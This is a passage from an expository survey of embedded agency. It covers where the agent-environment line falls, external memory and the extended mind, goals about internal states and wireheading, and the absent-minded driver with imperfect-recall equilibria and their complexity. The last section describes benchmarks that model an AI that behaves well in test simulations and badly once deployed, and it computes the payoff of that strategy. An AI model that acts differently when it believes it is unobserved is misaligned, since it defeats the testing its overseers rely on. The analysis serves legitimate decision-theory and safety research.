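
Meulemans and colleagues drop the separation between agent and environment from the agent's beliefs. Their agents assign probabilities to "universes", each a complete law for everything that happens, including the agent's own actions. The agent therefore predicts its next action the same way it predicts its next observation. To avoid circularity, they construct a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor, and prove that it exists. This predictor is an alternative to the reflective oracle and is just as idealised, since it covers every universe that a program can simulate.

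Their approach also contains a reply to the closed-system argument. Each universe on the list is closed, and no decision remains to be made in it. But the agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it doesn't know what it will do, and it can compare actions by asking how much reward to expect given that it takes each one. Suppose the corridor robot has seen the left signal and thinks it 90% likely that its program follows signals and 10% likely that its program turns the other way. Given that it turns left, it expects a reward of 1, and given that it turns right, 0. So it turns left. (The action can also be evidence about other agents with similar programs, which matters when those agents predict one another.)

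The comparison depends on the robot's uncertainty about itself. The expected reward given a right turn is the probability-weighted sum of rewards over the universes in which the robot turns right, divided by the total probability of those universes. This is well defined when that total is 10%. The total falls as the robot sees itself follow one signal after another, but the expected reward stays well defined as long as any universe on the list still allows a right turn. If the robot knew its full state and could work out with certainty that it would turn left, the total would be zero, and the value of turning right would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

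## The view that the line between agent and environment is a modelling choice

So far, the corridor robot has stored its bit internally. It could instead write "L" or "R" in a notebook and carry the notebook to the junction. If the line between agent and environment is a modelling choice, then whether the letter is part of the robot's internal state depends on where the modeller draws that line, and there is usually more than one reasonable place to draw it.

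In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that traditional models treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment. Someone who thinks the line between the two is a modelling choice can accept this objection and keep using the models, but needs to know which results change when the line moves.

### What changes when the line moves

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, starts with programs that play arcade games. The game produces a high-resolution screen image, a routine shrinks it, and a neural network uses the smaller image to choose an action. A modeller can treat the routine as the last part of the environment or the first part of the agent. The program runs the same either way, but the optimal value function will generally differ.

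Suppose the robot in the corridor has a coloured filter on its camera that blocks the signal. If we count the filter as part of the agent, the environment does supply the signal, and the optimal policy earns 1. If we count the filter as part of the environment, the signal never reaches the agent, and the optimal policy earns 1/2. The actual robot, with its filter, earns 1/2 under either description.

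Optimal policies and optimal values therefore depend on where the modeller draws the line between agent and environment. So do Bellman errors, which measure how far value estimates are from satisfying the Bellman equation. The expected return of a fixed policy does not depend on the line, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns. Many learning algorithms are also unaffected, since they do the same arithmetic on the same numbers wherever the line is.

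Theorems about those algorithms can depend on where the modeller draws the line. In Jiang's smallest example, a learner plays a one-step game with only one action. Half the time it is in situation A, where the action gives a reward of 1, and half the time in situation B, where the reward is 0. The learner can't tell A from B, so it predicts 0.5 for both. A second modeller describes the same game as a single situation in which a coin toss decides whether the reward is 1 or 0.

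The learner gets the same data either way. But a standard guarantee assumes that the true expected reward is among the learner's candidate predictions, which is true on the second description and false on the first. A more tolerant version of the guarantee subtracts a penalty when the assumption fails. With unlimited data, it promises 0.5 on the second description and

$$0.5-2\sqrt{0.25}=-0.5$$

on the first, where 0.25 is the mean squared error of the predictions. No reward is below 0, so the second promise is worthless. It is also needlessly gloomy, because a learner with one action earns 0.5 whatever it believes.

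Jiang fixes this by stating the assumptions as averages over the data that the learner's possible policies would generate, instead of state by state. The guarantee is then 0.5 under both descriptions. Jiang also proves similar results for fitted Q-iteration, a relative of Q-learning that works from a fixed set of data. Jiang admits that the general test for whether an analysis depends on where the line is drawn is not perfectly rigorous, and does not ask theorists to give up the older kind of analysis, which is often easier.

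An extreme choice is to put the simulator's random number generator inside the environment state. Every transition then becomes deterministic, and the optimal policy can use the result of every coin toss in advance. Imitating such a policy can fail when the learner observes less of the state. Suppose the corridor robot has to stop and listen for the rewarded side, but the planner demonstrating the task can read the side from the simulator's memory. The planner walks straight to the junction and turns correctly. A robot that copies it never stops to listen and earns 1/2. Jiang proves that demonstrations from an optimal policy can be completely useless to such a learner, and raises this as a problem for methods that train a network to imitate a planner with access to the simulator's memory.

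### Whether agency depends on the line

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, apply the idea to whether something is an agent at all. They start from four conditions, due largely to Barandiaran and colleagues (2009). An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make other choices before deciding whether a system meets each condition, and they call these choices a reference frame.

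They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Citing Anna Harutyunyan's unpublished manuscript *What Is an Agent?* (2020), they note that one could plausibly draw the line around the person alone or around the person and the stick. What counts as the source of an action depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing that, so some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from silly ones.

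Whether the corridor robot adapts to the signal also depends on what the observer counts as adaptation. The robot follows a fixed rule of turning the way the bit indicates, so it adapts if any difference in behaviour counts, but not if only changes to the rule do.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof or rigorous definition of a frame. Their claim about the boundary between agent and environment has the strongest mathematical support, but they cite the wrong result for it, Jiang's Proposition 10. That proposition concerns whether a learner can tell from finite data that its candidate value functions include the true one. The evidence that optimal policies depend on the boundary is in Jiang's examples and a separate list of affected quantities.

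Abel and colleagues also say that the choice of frame is arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that one must be chosen. In physics, formulas convert measurements from one reference frame to another. Nobody has such formulas for agency, so the comparison with physics is still loose. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention Daniel Dennett's proposal to describe a system as an agent when that is useful. If the proposal is right, some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues say in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field's lack of a standard model of an agent makes the boundary between agent and environment hard to study in a general way, so this lack may also have held the subject back.

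### A notebook in place of a bit

Memory is the clearest case of a variable that can be on either side of the line. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999), in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, divide an agent into a set of memory bits and a learner that remembers nothing from one step to the next. The learner receives the current observation and the bits, then chooses an ordinary action and can also change the bits. Changing them alters what the learner will see later, so it can do without internal memory.

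In the corridor, the environment state now consists of the rewarded side, the robot's position and the letter on the page. The robot sees its surroundings and the page, and it uses the letter as it used the bit. *The act of remembering* (2020) defines an external memory in general as a finite set of memory states, a finite set of writing actions, a distribution over starting states, and the probabilities of each new memory state given the old one, the writing action and what happened in the environment.

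The designer has to enlarge the set of actions, either by adding separate actions that each change one bit of memory or by having every ordinary action also specify a complete new setting of the memory. With three moves and ten bits, the first design has 13 actions and the second has $3\times2^{10}=3{,}072$.

With the smaller set, each writing action takes up a time step. A corridor robot that stops to write reaches the junction one step later, and at $\gamma=0.99$ it loses 1% of its return. Peshkin and colleagues suggest not discounting the steps spent on writing. That removes the loss, but a changing environment will still change while the robot writes. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) uses the combined actions in its version of their method to make a comparison with other methods fair.

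With combined actions, moving the bit into the notebook does not change what the robot can do. The corridor has four observations and the page has two possible letters, so there are eight combinations of the two. For each, the robot picks one of three moves and one of two letters to leave on the page. That gives

$$6^8=1{,}679{,}616$$

deterministic policies. If the bit is inside the robot, the designer must specify a move and a new bit for each combination of observation and old bit. There are again 1,679,616 rules, and they are the same rules. Each one produces the same movements with the same probabilities and earns the same return.

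This works for any finite memory. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) notes that adding the memory to both the state and the observation turns a POMDP with a finite-memory policy into one with a memoryless policy. Conversely, Peshkin and colleagues point out that finite-state controllers already include every policy with an external memory.

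Moving the line changes what counts as a policy. With an internal bit, the designer chose an update rule and actions as separate problems, whereas a notebook makes both part of a single search for the best memoryless policy. The search is no easier, since it covers the same 1,679,616 rules, and Peshkin and colleagues cite a proof by Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the division between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control over its environment. For example, a mark on the corridor wall is only an observation until the robot has a pencil and can make marks itself.

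### Learning what to write

Writing brings no reward by itself, which makes it hard to learn. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot writes the side the signal showed, and $q$ the probability that it turns the way the page indicates. Its expected reward is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

If it writes at random, $p=1/2$ and the reward is 1/2 whatever $q$ is, so the robot has no reason to trust the page. If it ignores the page, $q=1/2$ and the reward is 1/2 whatever it writes, so it has no reason to write carefully. A learner that starts with both at 1/2 gets no guidance from small changes to either habit alone. Even at $p=q=0.6$ it earns only 0.52. (A robot that always writes the wrong side and always disobeys the page earns 1, because the letters mean whatever its habits make them mean.)

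The same formula applies to a robot with an internal bit, unless the designer has supplied the rule for updating the bit, so the robot doesn't have to learn it. The difficulty therefore comes from having to learn how to use the memory, and the line between agent and environment affects which part of the learning system has to handle it.

Peshkin and colleagues tested this with a simulated cart that carries loads from one end of a track to the other. The cart cannot sense whether it is loaded, so its observations in the middle of the track don't determine which way it should go. One external bit is enough to solve the problem. They compared SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that evaluates the policy the agent is following, with VAPS, which adjusts the policy towards higher returns. In 50 runs of 1,000 trials each on a track with five locations, both usually found the best route, which takes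 nine steps.

Then they added a second loading place where picking up a load led to a punishment. VAPS still came close to the best policy in every run, but SARSA did not. The version of SARSA used here assigns equal blame to every choice made during a bad trial, whereas VAPS adjusts each choice according to how much more often the cart made it than expected under its policy. If the cart takes an action once, the excess is 0.95 if the action had a probability of 0.05, but only 0.05 if it had a probability of 0.95. The rare mistake therefore gets 19 times the blame, and the cart keeps its good habits, including what it has learned to write.

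### What else can change the page

A notebook can get wet. If the bit is internal, the update rule $\varphi(z,a,o)$ allows it to change only in response to the robot's own actions and observations. Once the bit belongs to the environment, anything in the environment can alter it. Suppose that on each of ten steps there is a 10% chance that something switches the letter. The page is then still right at the junction with probability

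$$\frac{1+0.8^{10}}{2}\approx0.55,$$

which is hardly better than guessing. The designer could also include such errors in an internal update rule, as with agents that lose their memories in the T-maze. So the risk depends on what can physically reach the bit, and a modeller who calls the bit internal and leaves the errors out may simply be wrong about the robot. The line is a choice, but the model that goes with it makes claims that an experiment can test.

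*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of when the environment serves as memory. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some different observation came earlier. If the notebook starts blank and the robot writes "L" only after a left signal, seeing "L" guarantees that there was a left signal. The paper proves that an agent can drop at least one observation from any history that contains an artifact without losing information about the next observation. Noise can destroy an artifact's guarantee. If a smudge can turn a blank page into an "L", the letter no longer guarantees an earlier left signal, even if there was one 99% of the time.

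They also measured how much internal capacity an artifact can replace. Simulated agents looked for a goal on a 13 by 13 grid, and some could see a path marked on the ground. A simple learner that saw the shortest path and had 16 weights per action collected more reward than one that saw no path and had 64. This result is better evidence about maps than about memory, since the experimenters drew the path and it led to the goal. In another experiment the path appeared as the agent moved, which is closer to a notebook. Martin and colleagues report that leaving a trail was enough for agents to benefit, though their design included no instruction to use it.

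External stores are also common in recent software agents, which save information as they work and look it up later. *Belief Memory* (2026) treats such a store as an approximation to the belief state. The agent queries the store with the current observation, acts on that observation and the information it retrieves, and then updates the store.

### Building a state as part of behaviour

If writing in a notebook is an action, then an agent can make a good state by acting. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, think the field has overlooked this. In the standard model, the environment provides a Markov state, and in deep reinforcement learning, the agent is supposed to learn one internally. They are interested instead in agents that rearrange their surroundings to make acting easier. One example, from David Kirsh, is tidying a workspace before starting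 work. Another, from Kirsh and Maglio, is that expert Tetris players turn a falling piece on the screen more often than necessary, although they could turn it in their heads.

They argue that reward maximisation alone does not explain such behaviour. Tidying up may well lead to more reward, but they consider whether the pursuit of reward drives it a separate question. They also argue that preparation is hard to credit, because it leads to reward only later and through other actions. They say a learner that relies on the Bellman equation treats the missing information as noise, so it might discover note-taking by luck, but not reliably. As further evidence, they note that designers of deep learning agents routinely add training objectives besides reward for the agent's internal representation.

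The corridor formula supports the point about learning, since reward gives a beginner no reason to write or to read. But it doesn't show that a robot which has learned to write does so for any reason besides reward. The notebook raises its return from 1/2 to 1, which is an instrumental reason to write, and Peshkin's cart learned to use its bit from reward alone. Harutyunyan and colleagues reply to one version of this objection, in which the agent weighs the effort of thinking against the effort of writing things down. They say this replaces one hard optimisation problem with another, which may need a third to solve it. This is a fair complaint about how an agent could work out when to take notes, but a weaker argument that note-taking has a purpose other than reward.

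### Otto's notebook

Their main case study is the extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. In Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment, Inga and Otto are going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that if the notebook is always available, there is no relevant difference between her memory and his notebook, so Otto's mind extends beyond his head.

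Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that this confuses being connected to a process with being part of it. In their view, Otto uses the notebook, but it remains outside his mind. Adams also argues that the notebook lacks whatever makes a process cognitive, because it contains only dead symbols. Later defenders of the thesis have moved away from the claim that the notebook does the same job as memory. Some stress how well brain and notebook complement each other, and others hold that people make sense of the world in the interaction itself.

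Reinforcement learning helps with only part of this dispute. The robot with a bit and the robot with a notebook have the same 1,679,616 rules available, which supports the claim that the two memories can do the same job. This doesn't support the claim that the notebook is part of the robot's mind, because the returns would be the same either way.

Harutyunyan and colleagues want a principle that covers the relation between agent and environment, and call it coherence. They put the features $\phi$ through which the environment appears on the outside and the weights $w$ that the agent gives them on the inside. Ordinarily the product of the two is a real number that estimates value. They let both be complex numbers, each with a size and an angle, so that for a single feature

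$$w^*\phi=|w||\phi|\bigl[\cos(\theta_\phi-\theta_w)+i\sin(\theta_\phi-\theta_w)\bigr],$$

where $w^*$ is the complex conjugate of $w$. If the angles agree, the imaginary part is zero and the real value is as large as it can be. If both sizes are 1 and the angles differ by 60 degrees, the real part is 0.5 and the imaginary part about 0.87. They interpret the imaginary part as the agent's unresolved confusion. An action can then be worthwhile because it brings the angles together, which is how they want to account for tidying a desk or taking notes.

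Harutyunyan and colleagues answer Adams and Aizawa that the notebook contributes to coherence in the same way whether it counts as a feature or as part of the weights. Their formula therefore doesn't depend on how the dispute is settled, but Adams and Aizawa could accept the formula and still put the notebook outside Otto's mind. Coherence is also, for now, a suggestion about what a theory might look like. There is no procedure yet for the corridor robot to learn an angle for "L", and Harutyunyan and colleagues leave the full technical and theoretical development to future work. They acknowledge that the change disturbs the usual Bellman equation and that complex numbers have no order, so a learner can't simply choose the action with the largest value.

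### Goals about internal states

After drawing the line, a modeller can ask whether an agent's goal concerns things inside it or outside it. Cartesian world models, a framework for asking this, add the agent's internal states to a POMDP as a separate type of object and leave out the reward and the discount factor. The four resulting types (environment states, observations, internal states and actions) change from step to step much as in the joint process of environment and memory. The new part is the goal, a utility function that can depend on any of the four types and on the time. For example, an agent that wants paperclips has a utility over environment states, one that cares only about twitching has a utility over actions, and one that wants to feel pleased has a utility over its own internal states.

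Suppose the corridor robot has a second bit that its sensors set to 1 when it reaches the rewarded arm. One robot's goal is to be in the rewarded arm, and another's is for this bit to be 1. As long as only the sensors can set the bit, the two behave identically. If both are then given an action that sets the bit directly, the first robot ignores it, because setting the bit doesn't move it to the rewarded arm. The second sets the bit at the start and never needs to enter the corridor.

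People call the second robot's behaviour wireheading, after putting a wire into the brain's pleasure centres. But if the bit is a mark in a notebook, the same goal concerns the environment, and the robot simply prefers a certain mark on paper. The framework's designers also doubt that wireheading is a natural category. They describe one agent that would alter its own internal state and another that would put on a virtual reality headset to control its observations. They note that either might be puzzled by an agent that cares about the environment and does neither.

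### When behaviour reveals the goal

An action that affects only the bit distinguishes the two robots, but behaviour is usually consistent with several goals. A person who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality may care about the real world, or she may care only about her observations and intensely dislike observing herself going in. The second explanation is more contrived, and the framework's designers would choose the simpler one. Simplicity doesn't always favour one goal, however. In a thermostat, each temperature reading corresponds to exactly one internal state, so a goal about readings and a goal about internal states are equally simple.

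They do give a case in which behaviour rules out a type of goal. The whole environment is a switch, and the agent can flip it or leave it alone. If the agent preferred the switch to be up, it would leave it up, and if it preferred down, it would leave it down. An optimal agent that flips the switch at every step therefore can't have a goal that concerns only the switch's position, unless it is indifferent between the two. It may simply like flipping. (The argument also needs the preference to stay the same over time, although the framework allows utilities that change. An agent that wanted the switch up at even steps and down at odd ones could flip it for ever.)

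One reader objected to a more general version of this argument, in which repeated sequences of states and actions were supposed to exclude certain goals. If the utility is zero everywhere, every behaviour is optimal, so observing one sequence can't exclude anything. The respondent agreed and proposed assuming that no two sequences have the same utility, but was unsure how realistic this is. The reader suggested looking at all the policies that are optimal for the agent, since these, unlike a single run, show where it is indifferent.

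Any POMDP can be converted into a Cartesian world model by using the discounted reward as the utility, but some Cartesian world models have no equivalent POMDP. This is because the definition of equivalence requires both agents to have the same kind of internal state. An optimal agent in a POMDP acts on its belief state, so it has infinitely many possible internal states, while an agent in a Cartesian world model may have only two.

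They call this a technicality because it follows from the strict definition. Under a looser one, the beliefs might be sorted into finitely many groups, each matched to an internal state, but they leave that question open. In the original corridor the sorting is trivial, because the robot's belief in "left" is either 0 or 1 once it has seen the signal. Finite-state controllers already describe agents with small memories in a POMDP. Even a goal about internal states fits into a POMDP if the modeller adds the agent's memory to the environment state, as with the notebook.

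### Whether some lines are better than others

The framework's designers list one problem with it: the boundary between agent and environment is a feature of the model, not of the world. They guess that an agent that discovered this would stay capable, since people kept functioning after learning that they were made of atoms. Its goals might be less stable, because if it came to see itself as the whole universe, there would be nothing outside it for its goals to exclude.

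Another reader rejected the premise and pointed to Andrew Critch's work on boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a fence or a national border. On this account, a boundary approximately separates the causes inside a system from those outside. Some parts of the boundary carry influence inwards and others outwards, and the system acts in ways that maintain the separation. A modeller may still draw the line anywhere, but a line around a cell leaves far fewer influences across it unaccounted for than a line through the cell's middle.

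The corridor robot's casing meets this standard well if nearly everything that affects the robot's bit comes through its sensors. A notebook in a locked compartment meets it almost as well, but a letter chalked on the corridor wall meets it poorly because anyone who walks past can rub it out.

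## Whether an agent that forgets should judge single actions or whole policies

An agent that sees the state of an MDP or has perfect recall does equally well judging single actions or whole policies, because the best actions together form an optimal policy.

Whether an agent judges single actions or whole policies can make a difference if the agent forgets. The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). Game theorists and philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with the agent's reasoning in that example.

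### The absent-minded driver

A driver sits in a bar, planning his trip home. The highway has two exits that look the same. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he sleeps at a motel, worth 1. He knows that he is absent-minded and that at an exit he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so he won't be able to tell which exit it is.

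He therefore needs a single rule for both exits. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, he gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and ends up at the motel with probability $p^2$, so the plan is worth

$$V(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2.$$

The slope, $4-6p$, is zero at $p=2/3$, where the plan is worth 4/3. Even deciding by a fair coin flip gives 1.25, which is better than either deterministic rule.

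The driver has to toss the coin again at each exit, because if he tosses once in the bar and then always exits or always continues, he earns at most 1. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, use this difference to separate forgetful agents from absent-minded ones. A forgetful agent loses something it saw or chose. An absent-minded agent cannot tell whether it has already made the decision in front of it, so it uses one rule for several decisions and draws from it independently each time. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell (1957) with the proof that randomising can help only an absent-minded agent.

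### Second thoughts at an exit

Suppose the driver adopts the plan with $p=2/3$ and finds himself at an exit. His degree of belief that it is the first exit is a self-locating credence, which is a credence about where he is in a course of events whose layout he already knows. On 300 such trips he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so it seems natural to give the first a credence of 3/5.

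He now reconsiders what $p$ should be from here on. If this is the first exit, $p$ will apply at both and is worth $4p-3p^2$. If it is the second, $p$ is worth $4(1-p)+p=4-3p$. Altogether he expects

$$\tfrac35(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac25(4-3p)=\tfrac85+\tfrac65p-\tfrac95p^2,$$

which is largest at $p=1/3$. Switching seems to raise his prospects from 1.6 to 1.8.

But he has learned nothing since he left the bar, where he already knew that he would reach an exit. The advice is also bad, because a driver who follows it at both exits earns $V(1/3)=1$, no more than he could earn without randomising.

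The new plan also changes his credence. With $p=1/3$ he would be at the first exit three times out of four, and the same calculation gives $p=1/2$. Repeating it gives 5/12, and the results converge to 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call this plan time consistent, because a driver who follows it has no wish to change it at an exit. It is the only such plan, and its expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the fair coin's.

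They think the paradox is strongest if the driver has no coin to toss. He plans to continue, reaches an exit, and thinks it equally likely to be either one. Exiting then looks worth 2 and continuing 1. But if he is the sort of driver who exits when he reaches one, this must be the first exit, and he should continue.

### Holding the other exit fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but no paradox. In the bar, the driver chooses a rule for both exits, but at an exit he can choose only what to do there and has to take his behaviour at the other exit as given.

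Suppose, then, that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit whatever he does now. If he exits here, he expects

$$\tfrac35\cdot0+\tfrac25\cdot4=\tfrac85.$$

If he continues, he expects

$$\tfrac35\left(\tfrac13\cdot4+\tfrac23\cdot1\right)+\tfrac25\cdot1=\tfrac85.$$

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. (Piccione and Rubinstein include the same calculation in their original paper and say that discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson helped to shape it.)

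If the driver weights each exit by how often he visits it, the gain from continuing just once instead of exiting equals the slope of the whole policy's value, whatever the payoffs. Suppose he continues with probability $p_1$ at the first exit and $p_2$ at the second, so that he earns $p_1(4-3p_2)$ on average. This changes at a rate of $4-3p_2$ as $p_1$ rises and at a rate of $-3p_1$ as $p_2$ rises. When both probabilities equal $p$, the two rates add up to $4-6p$, the slope of $V$. Comparing single actions gives the same sum, because continuing gains $4-3p$ at the first exit and loses 3 at the second, which he reaches with probability $p$. At the best plan, this slope is zero.

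For any other plan, the driver would want to change what he does. If the other exit's $p$ is below 2/3, he should continue here, and if it is above 2/3, he should exit. But when $p$ is exactly 2/3, continuing and exiting are both worth 8/5, so at an exit he has no reason to follow the 2/3 probability he chose in the bar instead of simply turning off.

### What remains disputed about credence and control

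The two calculations at the exit use the same credence but assume different things about what the driver controls. These assumptions correspond roughly to causal and evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the driver judges an action by what it causes, and turning off here does not cause him to turn off anywhere else. Under evidential decision theory, he judges an action by what he should expect given that he takes it. Turning off here is evidence that he turns off at any exit he reaches, because he would reason the same way there.

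Aumann and colleagues objected that only some mysterious process would let the driver control his choice at an exit where he isn't. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply that assuming the driver's choice at the other exit is fixed is plausible but not compulsory. They ask what equally mysterious process convinces him that a change of mind now is a one-off, when he will later face identical circumstances.

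The driver's credence that he is at the first exit is also disputed. Counting visits to exits gives 3/5. The driver could instead count trips and divide each trip's probability equally among the exits it reaches. Trips that end at the first exit have probability 1/3, and the rest reach both exits, so the first exit gets $1/3+\tfrac12\cdot2/3=2/3$.

Philosophers know this disagreement from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty is woken once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug erases her memory between awakenings. Counting awakenings gives heads a probability of 1/3, and counting runs of the experiment gives it 1/2. Piccione and Rubinstein use a case with the same structure to argue against counting runs. At every awakening, Beauty is offered a bet that wins \$1.10 on heads and loses \$1 on tails. If her credence in heads is 1/2, she expects to gain 5 cents from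 the bet and accepts. But after tails she accepts twice, so she loses an average of 45 cents per run.

The argument assumes she judges each bet separately. If she reasons evidentially, she treats accepting now as evidence that she accepts at the other awakening too, so she counts a \$2 loss on tails and declines. In this case, then, a credence of 1/2 is risky only when she reasons causally.

Something similar happens on the highway. For each combination of credence and control, one can solve for the plan that the driver would not want to change:

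| Credence from counting | Choice covers | Plan he would keep ($p$) | Worth in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | This exit | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Visits | This exit and any later one | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Trips | This exit | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Trips | This exit and any later one | 1/2 | 1.25 |

The rows in which his choice covers later exits still aren't fully evidential, because they keep his credence fixed while he considers a new plan. A new plan would also be evidence about what he did at any earlier exit. If he counts trips and lets the credence change with the plan, each trip counts once and a plan is worth $4p-3p^2$ at an exit, exactly as in the bar. He then chooses 2/3 again. If he counts visits and does the same, a plan is worth

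$$\frac{2(4p-3p^2)}{1+p},$$

and he chooses about 0.53, because longer trips now get extra weight. So the original plan survives if he counts visits and reasons causally, or if he counts trips and reasons evidentially. The trouble comes from mixing the two.

Oddly, counting visits can change a probability without any new information, even when nobody has a decision to make. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a car that leaves at each of two exits with probability 1/2. At the start, a passenger assigns probability 1/2 to the car leaving by the first exit. At an exit, counting visits, she thinks it 2/3 likely that this is the first, so her probability that the car leaves by the first exit falls to $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=1/3$. In the same way, the absent-minded driver values his plan at 8/5 when he is at an exit, so he would turn down an offer of 4/3 to stop.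 Grove and Halpern pointed out that he would have considered this offer fair in the bar.

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) avoids the dispute by arguing that a well-formulated decision problem never lets an agent meet the same decision twice on one path. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may be called on first. Their only symmetric equilibrium is for both to continue with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. It pays 2 on average, which the driver cannot achieve, so the two-agent game isn't quite equivalent to the driver's problem.

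None of this casts doubt on which plan to adopt in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein say that commitment to the best plan is obviously the right rule of behaviour. They leave open how an agent without such a commitment should reason, and conclude that the formal model of the decision does not settle it. This is less of a problem for someone designing an agent, who chooses the policy in advance and can judge it by $V$.

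### Multiselves equilibria

The idea of holding other choices fixed applies to any forgetful agent. Each situation the agent can distinguish gets its own imagined self, which chooses what to do there. A policy is a multiselves equilibrium if no self can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. If the agent can meet the same situation more than once in a run, the definition must also specify whether a change there applies to one visit or to every visit.

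*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines one version of equilibrium for each decision theory. In an evidential equilibrium, the agent cannot gain by changing what it does every time a particular situation occurs. In a causal equilibrium, it cannot gain by changing its action on only one of those occasions. Both versions measure gains from the start of the run, so neither definition has to specify what the agent should believe in a situation its policy never reaches.

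Every optimal policy is an equilibrium in both senses. For the evidential version, changing the rule for one situation produces another policy, and no policy beats the optimum. For the causal version, the gain from a single change is the slope of the policy's value in that direction, as with the driver, and at a maximum no available direction has a positive slope. Every evidential equilibrium is also a causal one, because if no change to the rule for a situation helps, small changes don't help either. The two versions differ only for absent-minded agents.

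(The guarantee does depend on how one models what the agent can distinguish. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, constructs a counterexample in which the best plan fails the test at the point of action, after dropping the assumption that the agent's information divides its decisions into separate groups.)

An equilibrium need not be optimal, so an agent that judges single actions can settle on a poor policy. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It earns 1 for left twice, 100 for right twice, and 0 for one of each. "Always left" is an equilibrium, because at either choice the agent assumes that the other is left, and going right would then earn 0 instead of 1. This holds however large the reward for right twice is, so an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

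An absent-minded agent can get stuck with a bad policy even when it faces only one situation. Tewolde and colleagues use a variant of the highway in which the driver earns 6 for continuing twice and then exiting, and 0 otherwise. If he always exits, he knows that he is at the first exit. Continuing once would only take him to the second, where he would exit for 0. So "always exit" is a causal equilibrium worth 0, but it is not an evidential one, because continuing with probability 2/3 at every exit has an expected payoff of 8/9.

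### How hard it is to find a good policy

The driver's value was a polynomial in $p$. In every problem of this kind where runs have bounded length, the expected reward is likewise a polynomial in the policy's action probabilities. Conversely, any polynomial in variables between 0 and 1 is the value function of some forgetful agent, up to how it is written. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials, for which no fast general method is known.

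Tewolde and colleagues combine earlier results with their own to compare the three goals for a single agent:

| Goal | Moderate precision | High precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a policy reaches a target reward | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an evidential equilibrium | Polynomial time, with few actions | PLS-complete, with few actions |
| Find a causal equilibrium | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

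At moderate precision, the running time may grow with $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. At high precision, it may grow only with the number of digits in $\varepsilon$. "With few actions" means that each situation has a fixed limit on the number of actions. PLS and CLS are classes of problems in which step-by-step improvement must eventually reach a solution but may take extremely long. Computer scientists believe that CLS is the easier class and neither has a polynomial-time method in general.

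Finding an optimal policy is hard even for very simple agents. Deciding whether any policy can reach a given target is NP-hard even if nothing in the world is random and the agent faces only one situation, at most twice per run. Having many available actions is enough to make the problem hard. Causal equilibria are easier to find because they can be checked using slopes alone, but this check cannot distinguish a good equilibrium from the bad ones described above.

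### The 2026 benchmarks

Experiments can partly show how much this matters in practice. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight algorithms on 61 problems with up to about 23 million decision points and outcomes. Some were random, and others resembled the game Battleship, except that the agent forgot every shot that missed. A medical system might similarly have to delete the records of unsuitable donors.

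The remaining problems were about testing AI systems in simulation. In one small example, an agent earns 10 for bad behaviour once deployed and 1 for good behaviour. Before deployment, a tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5, and after a first simulation runs another with probability 4/5. The agent can't tell simulation from reality, and bad behaviour in a simulation ends the run with 0. If it behaves well with probability $q$, it expects

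$$(0.2+0.16q+0.64q^2)(10-9q).$$

This reaches its maximum of 2.43 at $q\approx0.55$, compared with 2 for always behaving badly and 1 for always behaving well. An agent that could recognise the simulations would earn 10, so most of the restraint comes from the forgetful agent's inability to tell whether it is in one.

Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for the true optimum. The other seven algorithms follow gradients, so they look only for causal equilibria. Three are forms of gradient descent, used here to maximize, and four are forms of regret matching, a method researchers developed for games such as poker. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current mixture of actions. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. The variant RM+ also resets negative totals to zero after each step.

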